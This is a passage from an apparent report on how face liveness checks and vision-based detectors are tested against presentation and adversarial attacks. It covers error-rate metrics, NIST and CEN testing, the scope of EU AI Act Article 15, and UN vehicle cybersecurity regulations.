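APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. The tester calculates APCER separately for each type of attack, so that good results on easy attacks don't hide a weakness against others. If a product stops all of 100 printed photographs but accepts 40 of 100 masks, its combined error rate is 20%, but its APCER for masks is 40%. BPCER measures how often the product rejects honest users, which is needed because a product could reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everyone.

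The standard also measures complete systems by the share of impostor attacks that pass both the liveness check and the face match. This is closer to what a bank needs to know. The standard leaves the pass mark to the certification scheme or the customer.

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against the same kinds of attack later. If none of 150 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. A criminal who made 50,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 1,000 times.

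The US standards institute NIST tested 82 liveness-detection algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of attack, covering both impersonation and evasion (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). Some algorithms were good at detecting particular types, but none detected them all, so a good result on printed photographs did not guarantee a good result on masks.

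Neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor the NIST comparison covers attacks that replace the camera feed, as the Shanghai tax fraudsters did. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for testing defences against such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It distinguishes how the attacker gets false data into the system from what the data shows. The distinction matters because a product may recognise a crude deepfake but not notice that the picture no longer comes from the camera, or the reverse.

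A pass provides an error rate only for the attacks the laboratory tried, which may not include printed spectacles with patterns computed to fool the recogniser. A product that checks depth or the camera's identity might stop some untested attacks for the same reason it stopped the tested ones, but only a trial would show whether it does.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and does not specify how much the tester should know about the defence.

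The duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it doesn't cover many of the systems that papers on adversarial attacks cite as reasons for concern.

| System | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Face check that confirms a claimed identity | No: Annex III excludes one-to-one verification from its biometric category |
| Face search of a crowd | Yes, if it identifies people remotely |
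| Detector in a car | No: Article 2 leaves vehicles to their own legislation |
| Person detector in a private yard | Generally no, if it does not identify anyone |
| Person detector at a waterworks | Possibly, as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Person detector used by border authorities | Yes: Annex III lists the detection of people for border control |
| Network intrusion detection | Generally no: Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

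The list's biometric category covers a system that searches a crowd for faces but not a bank's face check at login, although criminals have repeatedly defeated such checks. The list reflects concern about surveillance and fundamental rights more than about fraud. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, which could include a camera alarm at a waterworks. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties, so whether such an alarm counts is open to dispute.

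Cars are high-risk in principle, but Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act, including Article 15, because Section B of Annex I lists vehicle legislation. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, has also postponed the duties. High-risk systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026, and AI in products covered by Annex I has until 2 August 2028. The 2028 date does not by itself make Article 15 apply to carmakers.

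### Vehicle approval

UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for which it gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a road sign also manipulates this information, but without touching the car. The regulation does not mention such stickers, so whether manufacturers test protection against them depends largely on whether they include them in the risk assessment and whether the approval authority asks about them.

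UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires compliance with Regulation 155 and adds driving tests in which the car must avoid obstacles including a stationary car, a motorcycle and a pedestrian dummy. The tests do not require the dummy to wear clothing patterned to hide it from the detector, so a car could pass them all even if an adversarial T-shirt can defeat its detector.

The United States does not apply either regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which contain no test of resistance to adversarial signs or clothing.
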